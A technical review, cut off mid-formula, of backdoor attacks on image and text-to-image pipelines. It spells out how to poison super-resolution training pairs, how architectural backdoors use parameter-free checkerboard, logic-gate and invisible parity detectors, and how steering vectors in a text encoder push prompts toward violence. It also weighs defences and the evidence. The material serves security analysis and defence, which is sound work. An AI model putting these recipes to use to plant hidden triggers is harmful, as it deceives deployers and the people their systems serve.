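# Defending image pipelines against backdoors: architecture inspection, control of training data and hardened pre-processing

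## What is an image pipeline, and where can a backdoor enter it?

An image pipeline is the series of steps that turns a picture or a text prompt into a final output. Security cameras use one, as do websites that generate illustrations from text. Some steps are ordinary code, written by engineers, with fixed rules that anyone with the source can read. Others are trained models, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that a training process has adjusted using example data. Nobody can tell from the weights what such a model will do with every possible input, so an attacker can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

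In *Hiding Behind Backdoors*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) planted a backdoor in an image enhancer. They urged deployers to inspect the architecture of their systems, regulate the collection and labelling of training sets, and harden their pre-processing models, which are the trained models that alter or describe an input before the main model receives it. They made these recommendations at the end of the paper and tested none of them.

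### A photograph and a prompt on their way through

In a surveillance camera at a station entrance, for example, the sensor records light and the camera compresses the result into a file. On a server, a decoder unpacks the file into a grid of pixel values, and a routine resizes the grid to the dimensions that the later models require. In a simple system, all of this is fixed code.

The next stage, enhancement, is the first to use trained models. An enhancer may brighten a dark frame, add colour, or turn a small picture into a larger, sharper one (a super-resolution model). A trained detector then marks the people in the frame, and another trained model may match each person across several cameras. This order matters for security because the detector never receives the original photograph. If the enhancer has smeared a person into noise, even a sound detector has only that noise to work from.

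In a text-to-image system, a tokenizer, which is fixed code with a vocabulary file, splits the prompt into pieces and looks up a number for each. A text encoder, which is a trained language model, turns those numbers into an embedding, a set of vectors that represents the prompt's meaning. The generator is also a trained model, and in most open systems it is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. The embedding guides each step, and a fixed schedule sets how much noise to remove. To save computation, many generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a trained image decoder then expands into pixels. A safety filter, which may be a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier, checks the prompt, the finished image or both.

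The number of trained parts in image pipelines has grown. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, FLUX has two, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Tuning Just Enough*). Developers usually treat these encoders as plug-and-play modules, so a single pipeline can contain components from several suppliers.

Fixed code is easier to check, but attackers can still tamper with it. *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) plants backdoors in the tokenizer, text encoder and image generator of text-to-image pipelines. In its motivating example, a fast-food company pays a technology firm so that any prompt with the word "burger" tends to produce a picture with the company's branding, blended in naturally enough that users do not notice.

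### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Triggers vary widely. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists attacks including one triggered by a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, one triggered by the sentence "I like this photo.", and one that turns the dog in "beautiful dog" into a zebra. In an example from Chen and colleagues, replacing a Latin "o" in the prompt "A dog on the bench" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same makes a compromised Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a bird. In photographs, the trigger can be a small square of white pixels or a physical object such as sunglasses.

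Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, hold that an effective trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise the odd behaviour would raise suspicion. The burger case is an exception. If the planted effect is mild enough, the attacker can choose a common word, and ordinary users will then set off the backdoor often. The attacker also doesn't have to be the one who enters a rare trigger. People copy prompts from strangers, and Chen and colleagues point out that prompt-rewriting tools can insert unusual characters that remain in the final prompt.

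A backdoor is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, which is an input altered to make an untampered model get it wrong. Datta and Shadbolt describe the best-known surveillance version, a shirt with a printed pattern that makes a detector label its wearer "vegetable" instead of "person". The designer found this pattern without tampering with the detector, by using how the model's output changes as the pixels change. An attacker with less access can send the model many queries, or build the pattern against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

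To plant a backdoor, an attacker chooses a pattern almost freely and then makes the model respond to it, which requires access before deployment. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor poisoning as the only kind of attack in the literature that needs control of both the training data and the data that the finished model receives. A clean supply chain can therefore keep a backdoor out, but it does not stop adversarial shirts, which work on models the attacker has not altered.

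### Three places to plant one

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) classifies backdoors by whether the attacker changes the model's training data, its weights or its computational graph, which is the set of operations the model executes and the connections between them.

Planting a backdoor through training data is called data poisoning. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker stamps a small patch on some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The developer trains the model without knowing about the tampering, and the model learns to associate the patch with that class.

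An attacker who has a finished model can add a backdoor without tampering with the original training data, either by editing the weights directly or by training the model further. Chen and colleagues backdoored the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 by training small add-on modules that amounted to fewer than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters. Their attacker had no access to the image generator or the original training data.

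An attacker can hide a backdoor in the computational graph, where it does not depend on learned weights. For example, they can add a connection that carries the raw image past the normal layers to a few fixed operations that respond to a checkerboard pattern.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, compared the three on image classifiers. They tested direct use on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. They tested fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, by adapting a German traffic-sign classifier to Belgian signs. For retraining from scratch, they kept the architecture, discarded all the weights and trained on celebrity faces.

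| Place of the backdoor | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with the trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Training data (BadNets) | 81.2% | 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
| Weights, edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass over the data | Gone |
| Computational graph | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

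The accuracy figures show each attack at its best, because the researchers trained every version 50 times and picked the most successful. This is fair, since a real attacker could do the same. A buyer who tested the models on ordinary images would measure 81.2% accuracy for the poisoned version and 81.4% for the unpoisoned one, and so would have no reason to reject the poisoned model.

In the table, retraining removed the poisoned-data backdoor because the defender switched to a different dataset. Retraining from scratch on the same poisoned images would probably plant the backdoor again. Fine-tuning is also less dependable than the table suggests. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers. Backdoors may also be harder to remove from image generators than from the small classifiers in the table. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026)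 reports a test in which one attacker planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, then five other parties modified the same model in turn, each using a different method. By human judgement, the original backdoors worked 98.8% of the time without the later modifications and 89.2% of the time after all five. None of the later parties was trying to clean the model, so the test shows that backdoors can survive incidental changes but doesn't measure how well they survive deliberate repair.

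### What each deployer controls

Which defences are open to a deployer depends mostly on which parts of the system it holds.

A company that trains its own enhancer or detector on pictures from outside contributors controls nearly all of its pipeline. It can screen images and labels before training, record the provenance of each batch (where it came from and who has changed it), drop a suspect contributor and retrain. It can also read the model's computational graph, and should do so if it copied the code from a public repository. But it doesn't control the contributors, and Datta and Shadbolt name crowdsourced collection as one way an attacker can get in.

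Many deployers instead download a model and fine-tune it. They have the weights and the graph, but usually not the training data, and they have no clean copy for comparison. They can examine the graph, cut out suspicious parts of the network, fine-tune further, and vet the data they add. They can also try trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. Research defences do not always fit this situation. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) realistically assumes that the defender has full access to the weights and architecture but lacks the training data and a clean model. However, it also assumes that the defender already knows the trigger phrase, which someone who has just downloaded a model almost never does.

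A deployer that only calls a hosted service cannot inspect the weights, the graph or the data, and has to rely on whatever the provider will document or guarantee. It still controls the input it sends and what it does with the output. Prompt filters and safety checkers do not require fine-tuning the model, as Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Responsible Diffusion*, their survey of diffusion models, so the deployer can run its own. It can strip zero-width characters from prompts and replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, which would remove the invisible character and the Cyrillic "o". The same cleaning would leave "beautiful dog" unchanged, because nothing about that phrase is unusual.

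Real systems mix these positions. A firm might train its own enhancer, download a text encoder and rent the generator. It would then have a different set of defences for each component.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. For a classifier, this is a simple count. For a generator, someone or something has to judge whether each picture contains the intended content, such as a zebra, and judges can differ. *Awakening the Hydra* used both human annotators and an automatic score for the match between text and image. For one rival attack with 500 planted concepts, the success rate was 86.7% according to the annotators and 90.8% according to the automatic score. Differences of a few points between attacks therefore mean little unless the same judge scored both.

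The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low rate can create a lot of unnecessary review work. Suppose 100 images in a set of 100,000 are poisoned, and a detector catches 90 of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag 999 clean images, so only about one in twelve flagged images will be poisoned.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how closely one image matches another. Its formula is

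PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take (255 in ordinary 8-bit images) and MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. If the MSE is 65, the ratio is 65,025 / 65, or about 1,000, and the PSNR is 30 dB. That corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Each further 10 dB means a tenfold smaller MSE. The enhancer that Datta and Shadbolt trained without any backdoor averaged 34.8 dB.

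The meaning of a PSNR value depends on which image is the reference. A high value against the clean original means that the enhancer worked as intended. An attacker who wants the enhancer to produce a blurred or noisy picture uses that picture as the reference, so a high value means that the attack succeeded.

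## How can poisoned training pairs teach an image enhancer to hide an object?

A super-resolution model learns from pairs of images, each made up of a small input and a target, which is the large, sharp version the model should produce from it. The model learns what a good enhancement looks like only from these pairs. If some targets show noise instead of a sharp image, and their inputs all carry the same unusual mark, the model learns to produce noise whenever an input carries that mark.

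Datta and Shadbolt call this a self-obfuscation attack because they have in mind a person who wants to disappear from surveillance footage. The attacker only needs to get altered pairs into the enhancer's training set, without touching the detector that looks for people or the resizing code that image-scaling attacks exploit.

### How the attacker builds the pairs

The attacker starts with an ordinary pair, input x and target y, and a class of object to hide, such as people. A segmentation model, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, finds the pictures that contain the class and outlines the object. The attacker then pastes a trigger onto the small input:

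x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

Here p is a random pattern of pixels, m is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Datta and Shadbolt put the trigger at the top left of the scene and gave each class its own pattern. The attacker damages the target image with random noise or a Gaussian blur, which smooths each pixel into its neighbours. The damage can cover the whole scene or only the object.

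The developer then trains the enhancer G as usual, adjusting its weights θ until its outputs match the targets:

θ* = arg min_θ (1/N) Σ L(G(θ, x′), y′)

L is the difference between an output and its target, and N is the number of pairs. The formula in the paper covers only the poisoned pairs. In practice the developer uses ordinary training code to minimise the same loss over the clean pairs too, so the model learns weights that fit both sets.

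Four numbers describe the strength of the attack. Datta and Shadbolt group them under the name "poison rate", although only P₀ and P₁ concern the share of examples that the attacker alters:

- P₀ is the share of the developer's pictures of the chosen class that come from the attacker. It was 1.0 throughout.
- P₁ is the share of those contributed pictures that the attacker poisons.
- P₂ is the extent of the area that holds the trigger, relative to the picture's dimensions.
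- P₃ is the share of that area that the trigger's pixels fill.

In most runs, the product P₀P₁, P₂ and P₃ were each 0.4. If P₂ applies to both height and width, the area covers 16% of the picture and the trigger replaces about 6.4% of all pixels, enough for anyone who looked at the input to see it.

### The experiment

Datta and Shadbolt trained EDSR, a widely used super-resolution model, to enlarge pictures by a factor of four. They used DIV2K, which has 800 training pictures and 100 validation pictures, and shrank the pictures to make the inputs. The target classes were people, cars and backpacks, which appeared in 303, 51 and 22 training pictures respectively. Poisoning 40% of each group altered about 121, 20 and 9 pictures, or 15.15%, 2.55% and 1.1% of the training set.

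The table gives the average PSNR in decibels. "Seen" pictures come from the training set and "unseen" ones from the validation set. P is the common value of P₀P₁, P₂ and P₃.

| Setting | Pictures without a trigger | Person | Backpack | Car | Reference image for the three object columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 34.8 | 32.1 | 29.3 | 33.5 | Clean original |
| No backdoor, random specks on the object | 32.9 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 28.9 | Clean original |
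| Noise on object, unseen, P = 0.4 | 32.5 | 24.3 | 6.7 | 8.6 | Attacker's target |
| Noise on object, seen, P = 0.4 | 32.7 | 26.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | Attacker's target |
| Noise on scene, seen, P = 0.4 | 33.7 | 28.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 | Attacker's target |
| Noise on scene, unseen, P = 0.4 | 31.2 | 27.7 | 19.4 | 21.9 | Attacker's target |
| Noise on scene, unseen, P = 0.8 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 16.5 | 20.8 | Attacker's target |
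| Noise on scene, unseen, P = 1.0 | 32.5 | 30.7 | 21.4 | 26.5 | Attacker's target |
| Blur on object, seen, P = 0.4 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 16.2 | 18.5 | Attacker's target |
| Blur on scene, seen, P = 0.4 | 33.4 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 22.6 | Attacker's target |

On unseen pictures, ruining the whole scene worked better than ruining only the object. The gap was 3.4 dB for people, but about 13 dB for backpacks and cars. Datta and Shadbolt explain that an enhancer can fill a scene with noise as soon as it recognises the trigger, but it must also locate an object to cover it, without having been given outlines to learn from. They attribute the better result for people to the larger number of poisoned examples. That is plausible, but the three classes also differ in size and appearance. They could have tested the explanation by cutting the poisoned pictures of people to nine, but did not.

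The gap between scores on training pictures and new ones shows how much of the object-only result was memorization. With nine poisoned backpack pictures, the enhancer scored 25.4 dB on pictures from its training set and 6.7 dB on new ones. A surveillance camera never records exactly the same frame twice, so the results on new pictures are the ones that matter to a deployer. Those results come from very few pictures. If the validation set has the same mix as the training set, it contains only about three backpack pictures and six car pictures.

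### What the PSNR values can and cannot show

The object columns use the clean original as the reference in the first two rows and the attacker's target in the other eight, so subtracting values across the two groups is meaningless. For example, the fall from 32.1 dB to 27.7 dB for people does not mean that the trigger made those pictures 4.4 dB worse.

Datta and Shadbolt also don't report how an unpoisoned enhancer would score against the attacker's targets. This matters because mild noise barely changes a picture. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels out of 255, an enhancer that ignored the trigger and restored the sharp picture perfectly would still score 28.1 dB against the noisy target, slightly more than the 27.7 dB in the table. Stronger noise would make the test more convincing, but only if it followed a fixed pattern. No model can predict fresh random noise,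 so none could reach 27.7 dB against strong noise that changed from picture to picture. The paper describes the targets as "wholly covered in noise", which suggests strong noise and therefore a pattern that the enhancer could memorise, but it doesn't give the noise's strength.

The very low scores are also puzzling. A score of 6.7 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 118 brightness levels. If the researchers calculated it over the whole picture, a failure to hide the backpack cannot explain it, because everything around the backpack would still match the target. Either the enhancer ruined much more of the picture than the backpack, which would also have hidden the backpack, or the score covers only the backpack's pixels.

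Datta and Shadbolt define a more direct measure, the difference in the object's region between the enhancer's output with the trigger and without it, but the table does not report it. Their example pictures show that the trigger can make the enhancer produce a ruined scene. However, they did not run a person detector on the enhanced pictures, so the table does not show how often a detector would miss someone.

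They conclude that an attacker can plant the backdoor without compromising ordinary pictures. Their results support this only partly. For pictures without a trigger, the score fell from 34.8 dB to between 31.2 and 33.7 dB, a loss of 1.1 to 3.6 dB. The largest loss multiplies the mean squared error by 10^0.36, or about 2.3, which a developer could notice by comparing the model with a trusted one.

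But the backdoor may not have caused all of the loss. The 33.7 dB and 31.2 dB rows have the same attack settings and differ only in whether the pictures were seen or unseen, and the researchers do not specify which pictures produced the 34.8 dB baseline. Even the row with random specks and no backdoor scored 1.9 dB below the baseline on clean pictures. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to separate the damage done by poisoning from ordinary variation.

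Datta and Shadbolt also report that the attack gets stronger as the poison rate rises. This holds for people, where the score rose from 27.7 to 29.4 and then 30.7 dB, but for backpacks and cars the score fell at P = 0.8 before rising at P = 1.0. The notation implies that all the settings rose together. If they did, the trigger grew along with the number of poisoned pictures, so even the result for people cannot be attributed to the extra poisoned pictures alone.

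### How realistic the attacker is

Because P₀ was 1.0, the attacker supplied every training picture of the chosen class. For people, that is 303 of the 800 training pictures (38%). An attacker could produce the same data with less control, by supplying 40% of the pictures of people and poisoning all of them, because the finished training set depends only on the product P₀P₁. That is still a large share for one contributor to a large crowdsourced collection, and the experiment included no smaller shares.

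Datta and Shadbolt pasted a digital trigger into the same corner each time, with no camera, lighting or viewing angle to distort it. They acknowledge that a real trigger might not be aligned so precisely. They cite earlier research in which triggers for face recognition withstood some shifts and colour changes but worked less well when partly covered. A person walking past a camera would cause all of these problems. If the attacker wanted to ruin the scene, a guard watching the screen would also see a frame full of noise.

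The researchers tested one enhancer and never placed triggers on several objects at once. They expect the attack to work on many other generative models. They mention that a pipeline might contain low-light enhancers or colourisation models, but they tested neither.

### The origin of the three recommendations

Datta and Shadbolt make the three recommendations, all untested, in the paper's closing sentences. They present controlling training data and hardening pre-processing models as parts of a single demand, to "enforce architectural inspection". Earlier, they note that existing methods for inspecting data or models could detect the poisoned pairs, and that the pairs might even reveal the attacker, since someone who wants to hide only themselves has to contribute many pictures of themselves that contain the trigger.

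The experiment is a direct argument for controlling data collection, because the attack enters through contributed training pairs. A reviewer who compared each target with its input would also have a good chance of catching a sharp picture paired with noise. Reading the enhancer's computational graph would reveal nothing, because the attack changes only the learned weights. Architecture inspection can help only by showing that a trained model stands between the camera and the detector, which could prompt someone to ask where its training pairs came from.

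### Later attacks by suppliers of finished models

Downloading a trained model saves a company the cost of training one, but it also gives attackers another way to attack. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) point out that training StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, takes up to 40 days on a graphics processor. Companies without the hardware or expertise will therefore get such models from third parties, some of which may be malicious.

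*I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to image-to-image networks, which turn one picture into another. The attacker trains a denoiser or super-resolution model and offers it for download. The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that shifts a model's output on almost any picture. The attacker computes it from ten ordinary pictures, repeatedly adjusting the pattern to bring the model's output closer to a chosen image. No pixel may change by more than 15 brightness levels out of 255.

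Control of training also lets the attacker protect the model's normal performance. At each step, one calculation gives the change in weights that would improve ordinary denoising (gₘ), and another gives the change that would improve the backdoor (g_b). When the two conflict, a method called PCGrad removes the conflicting part of the backdoor's change:

g_b ← g_b − (g_b · gₘ / ‖gₘ‖²) gₘ

Someone who only contributes pictures to another developer's dataset cannot do this.

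The researchers measured the result by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. Across five denoising networks trained this way, the outputs for triggered pictures matched the attacker's unrelated image with an SSIM of at least 0.9986. On clean pictures, each backdoored network scored within about 0.011 of its untampered counterpart. These results are much cleaner than those for EDSR, although the attacker had much more control.

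Jiang and colleagues also built a version that produces a normal-looking picture but misleads the next model in the pipeline. For this version, the target image is the clean picture plus a second faint pattern designed to confuse classifiers or detectors. The denoiser learns to add that pattern whenever the input contains the trigger. A pattern designed against one classifier fooled three others 72% to 86% of the time. Three object detectors made mistakes 68% to 87% of the time, but the researchers were trying to make them report objects that were not there, so the detector results are weak evidence of how well the attack would hide a person.

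Retraining the downstream models on adversarial examples reduced the attack's success rates to 36–46% for classifiers and 45–60% for detectors, but also lowered normal performance by about three points. Fine-tuning the denoiser did not help. After 50 passes over a set of clean pictures equal to 10% of the original training set, the triggered outputs still matched the attacker's image with an SSIM of at least 0.998. By contrast, in the image classifiers that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested, one pass removed a backdoor that had been edited into the weights by hand.

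### Poisoned targets that look normal

A target is easy to spot if it is full of noise or shows an unrelated picture. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to avoid this weakness. The attacker can only poison the training data and doesn't know which super-resolution model the developer will use.

For each original picture y, the attacker looks for a poisoned target y_p that solves

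min ‖f(y_p) − f(y_t)‖² subject to ‖y_p − y‖ ≤ ε

where y_t is the image whose features the attacker wants to plant, f is a substitute model that extracts features (its internal description of a picture), and ε limits the visible change. The poisoned target looks like the original to a person but resembles y_t to the substitute model. The attacker also optimises a faint trigger for the input, then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies candidate sets, to choose the pictures with the greatest influence on training.

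The poisoned targets had a PSNR of 28.97 dB against the originals, compared with 5.25 dB for targets made by the method of Jiang and colleagues. A PSNR of 28.97 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 9 brightness levels, which a person reviewing thousands of pictures would probably miss. Software that compares each target with its input might still detect the change, because the error is measurable and the SSIM of 0.69 is well below the score of 1 for a perfect match.

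With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 81–90% of triggered pictures across five super-resolution models, including EDSR, and three test sets. An attack counted as successful if a separate classifier, itself 92.42% accurate, found features of the attacker's image in the output. The enhancers did not reproduce the whole image. On ordinary pictures, PSNR fell by at most 0.19 dB, which raises the mean squared error by about 4%, so a developer checking picture quality would have no reason to suspect an attack.

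The poison rate mattered more than the choice of pictures. In tests on LIIF, one of the five models, poisoning 5% of the training set gave a success rate of 68% with carefully chosen pictures and 50% with random ones. At 20%, the success rates were 91% and 88%. Choosing the pictures well therefore helps most when the attacker can contribute only a few.

Guo and colleagues then passed the enhanced pictures to untampered models. Classifiers got 67–79% of the triggered pictures wrong, and detectors failed on 62–70%. The researchers counted a missed object as a successful attack, so this result is closer to hiding an object than the false detections in *I2I Backdoor* are. But detectors also miss objects in ordinary pictures. The researchers do not report how often the detectors failed when a clean enhancer processed the same triggered inputs, so the share of failures that the backdoor caused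 is uncertain.

Two simple defences try to destroy the trigger in the training inputs. Reducing the number of brightness levels left the attack's success rate at 70% or more on every model. JPEG compression lowered it gradually, with a sharp drop only for ESRGAN, but strong compression also removes the detail that an enhancer needs.

### Triggers in a second picture, and attacks without a trigger

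Some super-resolution models take the small picture to be enlarged and a sharp reference picture from which they borrow texture. *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the trigger only in the reference picture, so a deployer that screened only the pictures it wanted to enlarge would miss it.

Yang and colleagues poisoned 20% of 11,871 training pairs and tried six kinds of trigger on two models. On MASA-SR, a photographic filter worked best. The triggered outputs had a PSNR of 30.76 dB against the attacker's image on the main test set, while PSNR on clean pictures fell from 25.85 to 25.02 dB. A trigger that shifted the colours failed on the same model, scoring only 9.35 dB. Yang and colleagues suggest that it failed because MASA-SR's training routine randomly changes brightness and colour to help the model cope with varied pictures. If so, a training step that many developers already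 use can weaken some triggers by accident.

The results on the other model, TTSR, were weaker than the paper's summary implies. None of the six triggers scored above 16.3 dB against the attacker's image on any test set, which corresponds to a typical error of about 39 brightness levels. Quality on clean images also fell. On a set of manga drawings, it dropped from 35.12 dB to between 25.54 and 31.29 dB, which ordinary quality tests should reveal. Poisoned data alone therefore does not teach every architecture the backdoor well.

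Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, describe AdvSR, a method that trains adversarial behaviour into the weights of a super-resolution model. The attacker needs no access to the pictures that the deployer later processes. No secret trigger activates the behaviour, so AdvSR is not strictly a backdoor, and trigger inversion would find nothing. But the attack works on ordinary pictures, so its effects should show up in an ordinary test set. A deployer can look for them by running its own detector on that set with and without the enhancer and comparing the mistakes.

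## How can a backdoor sit in a model's architecture?

An architectural backdoor is part of a model's computational graph, whereas the attacks on enhancers described above hide behaviour in the learned weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues coined the term and built a three-part version for image classifiers. A path carries the raw picture to a late layer, a detector on that path responds to the trigger without using any learned parameters, and the network adds the detector's output to its normal values. An inspector has to look for these parts, although later attacks disguise or move them.

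### A path, a detector and a large signal

In an ordinary classifier, convolutional layers apply learned filters to small regions of the picture. A pooling layer shrinks the result to a fixed size, and the last layers choose a class. An attacker who publishes only an architecture does not know which filters the developer's training will produce, so cannot predict how they will alter a trigger. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore added a connection that sends the unfiltered picture straight to the pooling layer.

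Their first detector looked for a 3×3 block of white pixels, which an ordinary picture can easily contain. The improved version looks for a 3×3 checkerboard, where black and white pixels sit side by side. With pixel values x running from −1 for black to 1 for white, it computes

A = avgpool[(e^(βx) − δ)^α] × avgpool[(e^(−βx) − δ)^α]

Here avgpool averages over a 3×3 neighbourhood, and α, β and δ are constants the attacker chooses. White pixels make the left-hand factor large and black pixels make the right-hand factor large, so the product is large only where both colours occur together. For example, if β and δ are 1 and α is 10, a checkerboard with five white and four black pixels scores about 12,400, a solid white block scores about 2.3, and mid-grey scores zero.

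The network adds this score to the output of the pooling layer. The score is close to zero on most pictures, but a checkerboard makes it large enough to override what the earlier layers computed. This is how the trigger cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.2% to 10.0%.

### Why retraining leaves it in place

Retraining replaces learned parameters, and the detector has none. A developer who copies the architecture rebuilds the detector along with everything else.

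Training could still cancel the backdoor's signal, because the layers that receive it have learned weights. If the detector often fired on ordinary pictures, those weights would adjust, for instance by learning a copy of the signal and subtracting it. The attacker avoids this by making the detector very selective, because the weights can't learn to cancel the signal if no training picture triggers it.

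For their retraining test, Bober-Irizar and colleagues used faces of 12 celebrities from the IMDB-Wiki dataset and repeated the training 50 times. Before retraining, each attack worked more than 90% of the time. Afterwards, only the architectural backdoor remained, and its trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. Accuracy on clean images also fell modestly, which a developer might notice if they had an untampered version for comparison.

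In the researchers' example, the network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith, a label they had not chosen. The extra signal disturbs the network's internal values, and the learned weights determine which answer results. An attacker can therefore use this design to make a classifier wrong, but cannot choose which wrong answer it gives. The researchers suggested that controlling the answer would require several triggers or connections that treat the output classes differently.

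### Choosing the trigger and the answer

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) sets out to remove these limits. In its example, a camera on a private road reads number plates. A regular driver uploads a backdoored plate reader to a public model library, and the road's operator downloads it and fine-tunes it on local pictures. A sticker next to the plate then makes the system report the wrong number.

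They build detectors from logic gates, which are small operations that take zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. A NAND gate returns 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and chains of NAND gates can express any logical rule. One of their versions is

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

where sign returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. Standard neural-network software supplies all of these operations, and none has parameters that training could change. A chain of gates can check, for instance, that one input value is 1 and three others are 0. Searching combinations of four standard operations, the researchers found 1,067 exact ways to make a NAND gate, so an inspector cannot look for a single telltale formula.

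To choose the answer, the attacker works on the scores that the classifier gives each class just before it picks the highest. The backdoor subtracts the highest score from all of them. This leaves the resulting probabilities unchanged and makes every score zero or negative. It then alters the score z₀ of the attacker's class:

z₀ ← z₀ + v(1 − z_min)

Here v is the detector's output and z_min is the lowest score. Without the trigger, v is 0 and nothing changes. With the trigger, z₀ becomes at least 1 while every other score is at most 0, so the model predicts the attacker's class whatever its weights are.

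Another of their designs also stops training from weakening the backdoor. It multiplies the classifier's output f(x) by 1 − d(x), where d(x) is 1 for triggered pictures and 0 for the rest. A triggered picture then produces only zeros, whatever the weights are, so the weights would get no correction from triggered pictures even if some turned up in the training data.

An attacker can also add a precise detector to a finished model, because it doesn't affect how the model classifies ordinary pictures. Langford and colleagues took a trained ResNet18 classifier with 92.96% accuracy and inserted nine versions of the backdoor without retraining. Accuracy stayed between 92.96% and 93.06% for eight versions. It dropped to 90.76% for the ninth, whose imprecise detector interfered with the network's internal values.

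### Twelve types of architectural backdoor

Langford and colleagues sort architectural backdoors by three choices that the attacker makes:

- The detector may use only operators, such as pooling, or it may compare the input with constants stored in the graph.
- The detector's signal may travel on a separate path, share the path of the normal data, or repeatedly leave and rejoin it.
- The attack may force a particular answer or simply spoil the result.

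Combining two kinds of detector, three routes and two goals gives twelve types of backdoor, and the researchers built all of them for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Each one worked on 100% of triggered pictures without lowering accuracy on clean pictures. When they trained a backdoored network and a clean one from the same random starting point, the learned weights were identical bit for bit, so examining the weights would not reveal the backdoor.

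Ten of the types needed 6 to 22 extra lines in the model's definition. The median increase in running time was 5.4%, small enough to overlook. One type was more than 100 times slower than the clean model, which any user would notice.

All of these experiments used the checkerboard. The claim that an attacker can use any trigger is based on the properties of logic gates, and the researchers did not test it with a photographed sticker. A rule that checks for exact pixel values would probably miss a sticker seen at a new angle or in different light.

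The taxonomy matters to an inspector mainly because it shows where a detector can read its input. Langford and colleagues found that a detector can use any values whose meaning the attacker can predict without knowing the trainable weights, including the classifier's output scores and the embedding from a frozen encoder (one whose weights the developer leaves unchanged). Bober-Irizar and colleagues had thought that a detector needed a direct path from the input, and proposed rejecting any architecture that has one. An inspector who checked only for such paths would miss one of Langford and colleagues' backdoors, in the GoogLeNet classifier, which reads only the outputs and fires when a picture has features common to three classes.

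Childress and colleagues adapted this taxonomy and also list twelve types, but they sort attacks by how and when the attacker gains access, such as through the model's design, the compiler or an automated search. The types in the two lists do not correspond to each other.

### A trigger that nobody can see

A checkerboard trigger in the corner of a picture is visible to anyone who looks closely. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) keeps the path from the input to the pooling layer but uses a trigger that changes each pixel value by at most one level out of 255.

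The added path scales each pixel value to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 10,000 and rounds the result. The attacker adjusts the pixels so that nearly all the results are even. For example, a pixel value of 126 gives 4,941, and changing it to 127 gives 4,980. The detector applies (1 + cos πn)/2 to each result n, which gives 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and sums these to count the even results. It then sends e^(α(count − β)) to the pooling layer. This value stays close to zero while the count is well below the threshold β and grows very quickly above it.

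In the researchers' sample of 20 pictures, the PSNR between the original and the triggered version was always above 50 dB, so a person would see no difference. But the trigger depends on exact pixel values, so a pipeline that compresses the picture in the camera and resizes it on a server would probably destroy the pattern before the picture reached the model.

### Steering a shared text encoder

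Earlier studies of architectural backdoors dealt mostly with classifiers. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, applied the idea to models that handle both text and pictures, including text-to-image generators. In the generators, they modified the text encoder so that one of its layers computes

h′ = h + s·T(x)

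where h is the layer's normal output, T(x) is 1 if the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and s is a fixed set of numbers called a steering vector.

The attacker builds s from pairs of prompts that differ in one idea, such as "Couple on beach" and "Couple on beach with weapons". They run both groups through the encoder and average the layer's output for each:

s = λ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A is the average for prompts with weapons or other violence, μ_B is the average for plain prompts, and λ sets the strength. Adding s pushes the embedding towards violence but keeps most of its other information, so the generator can still draw the beach the user asked for.

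To detect the trigger, the encoder compares the number z of each piece of the prompt with the trigger's number τ:

T(x) = max σ(100(0.5 − |z − τ|))

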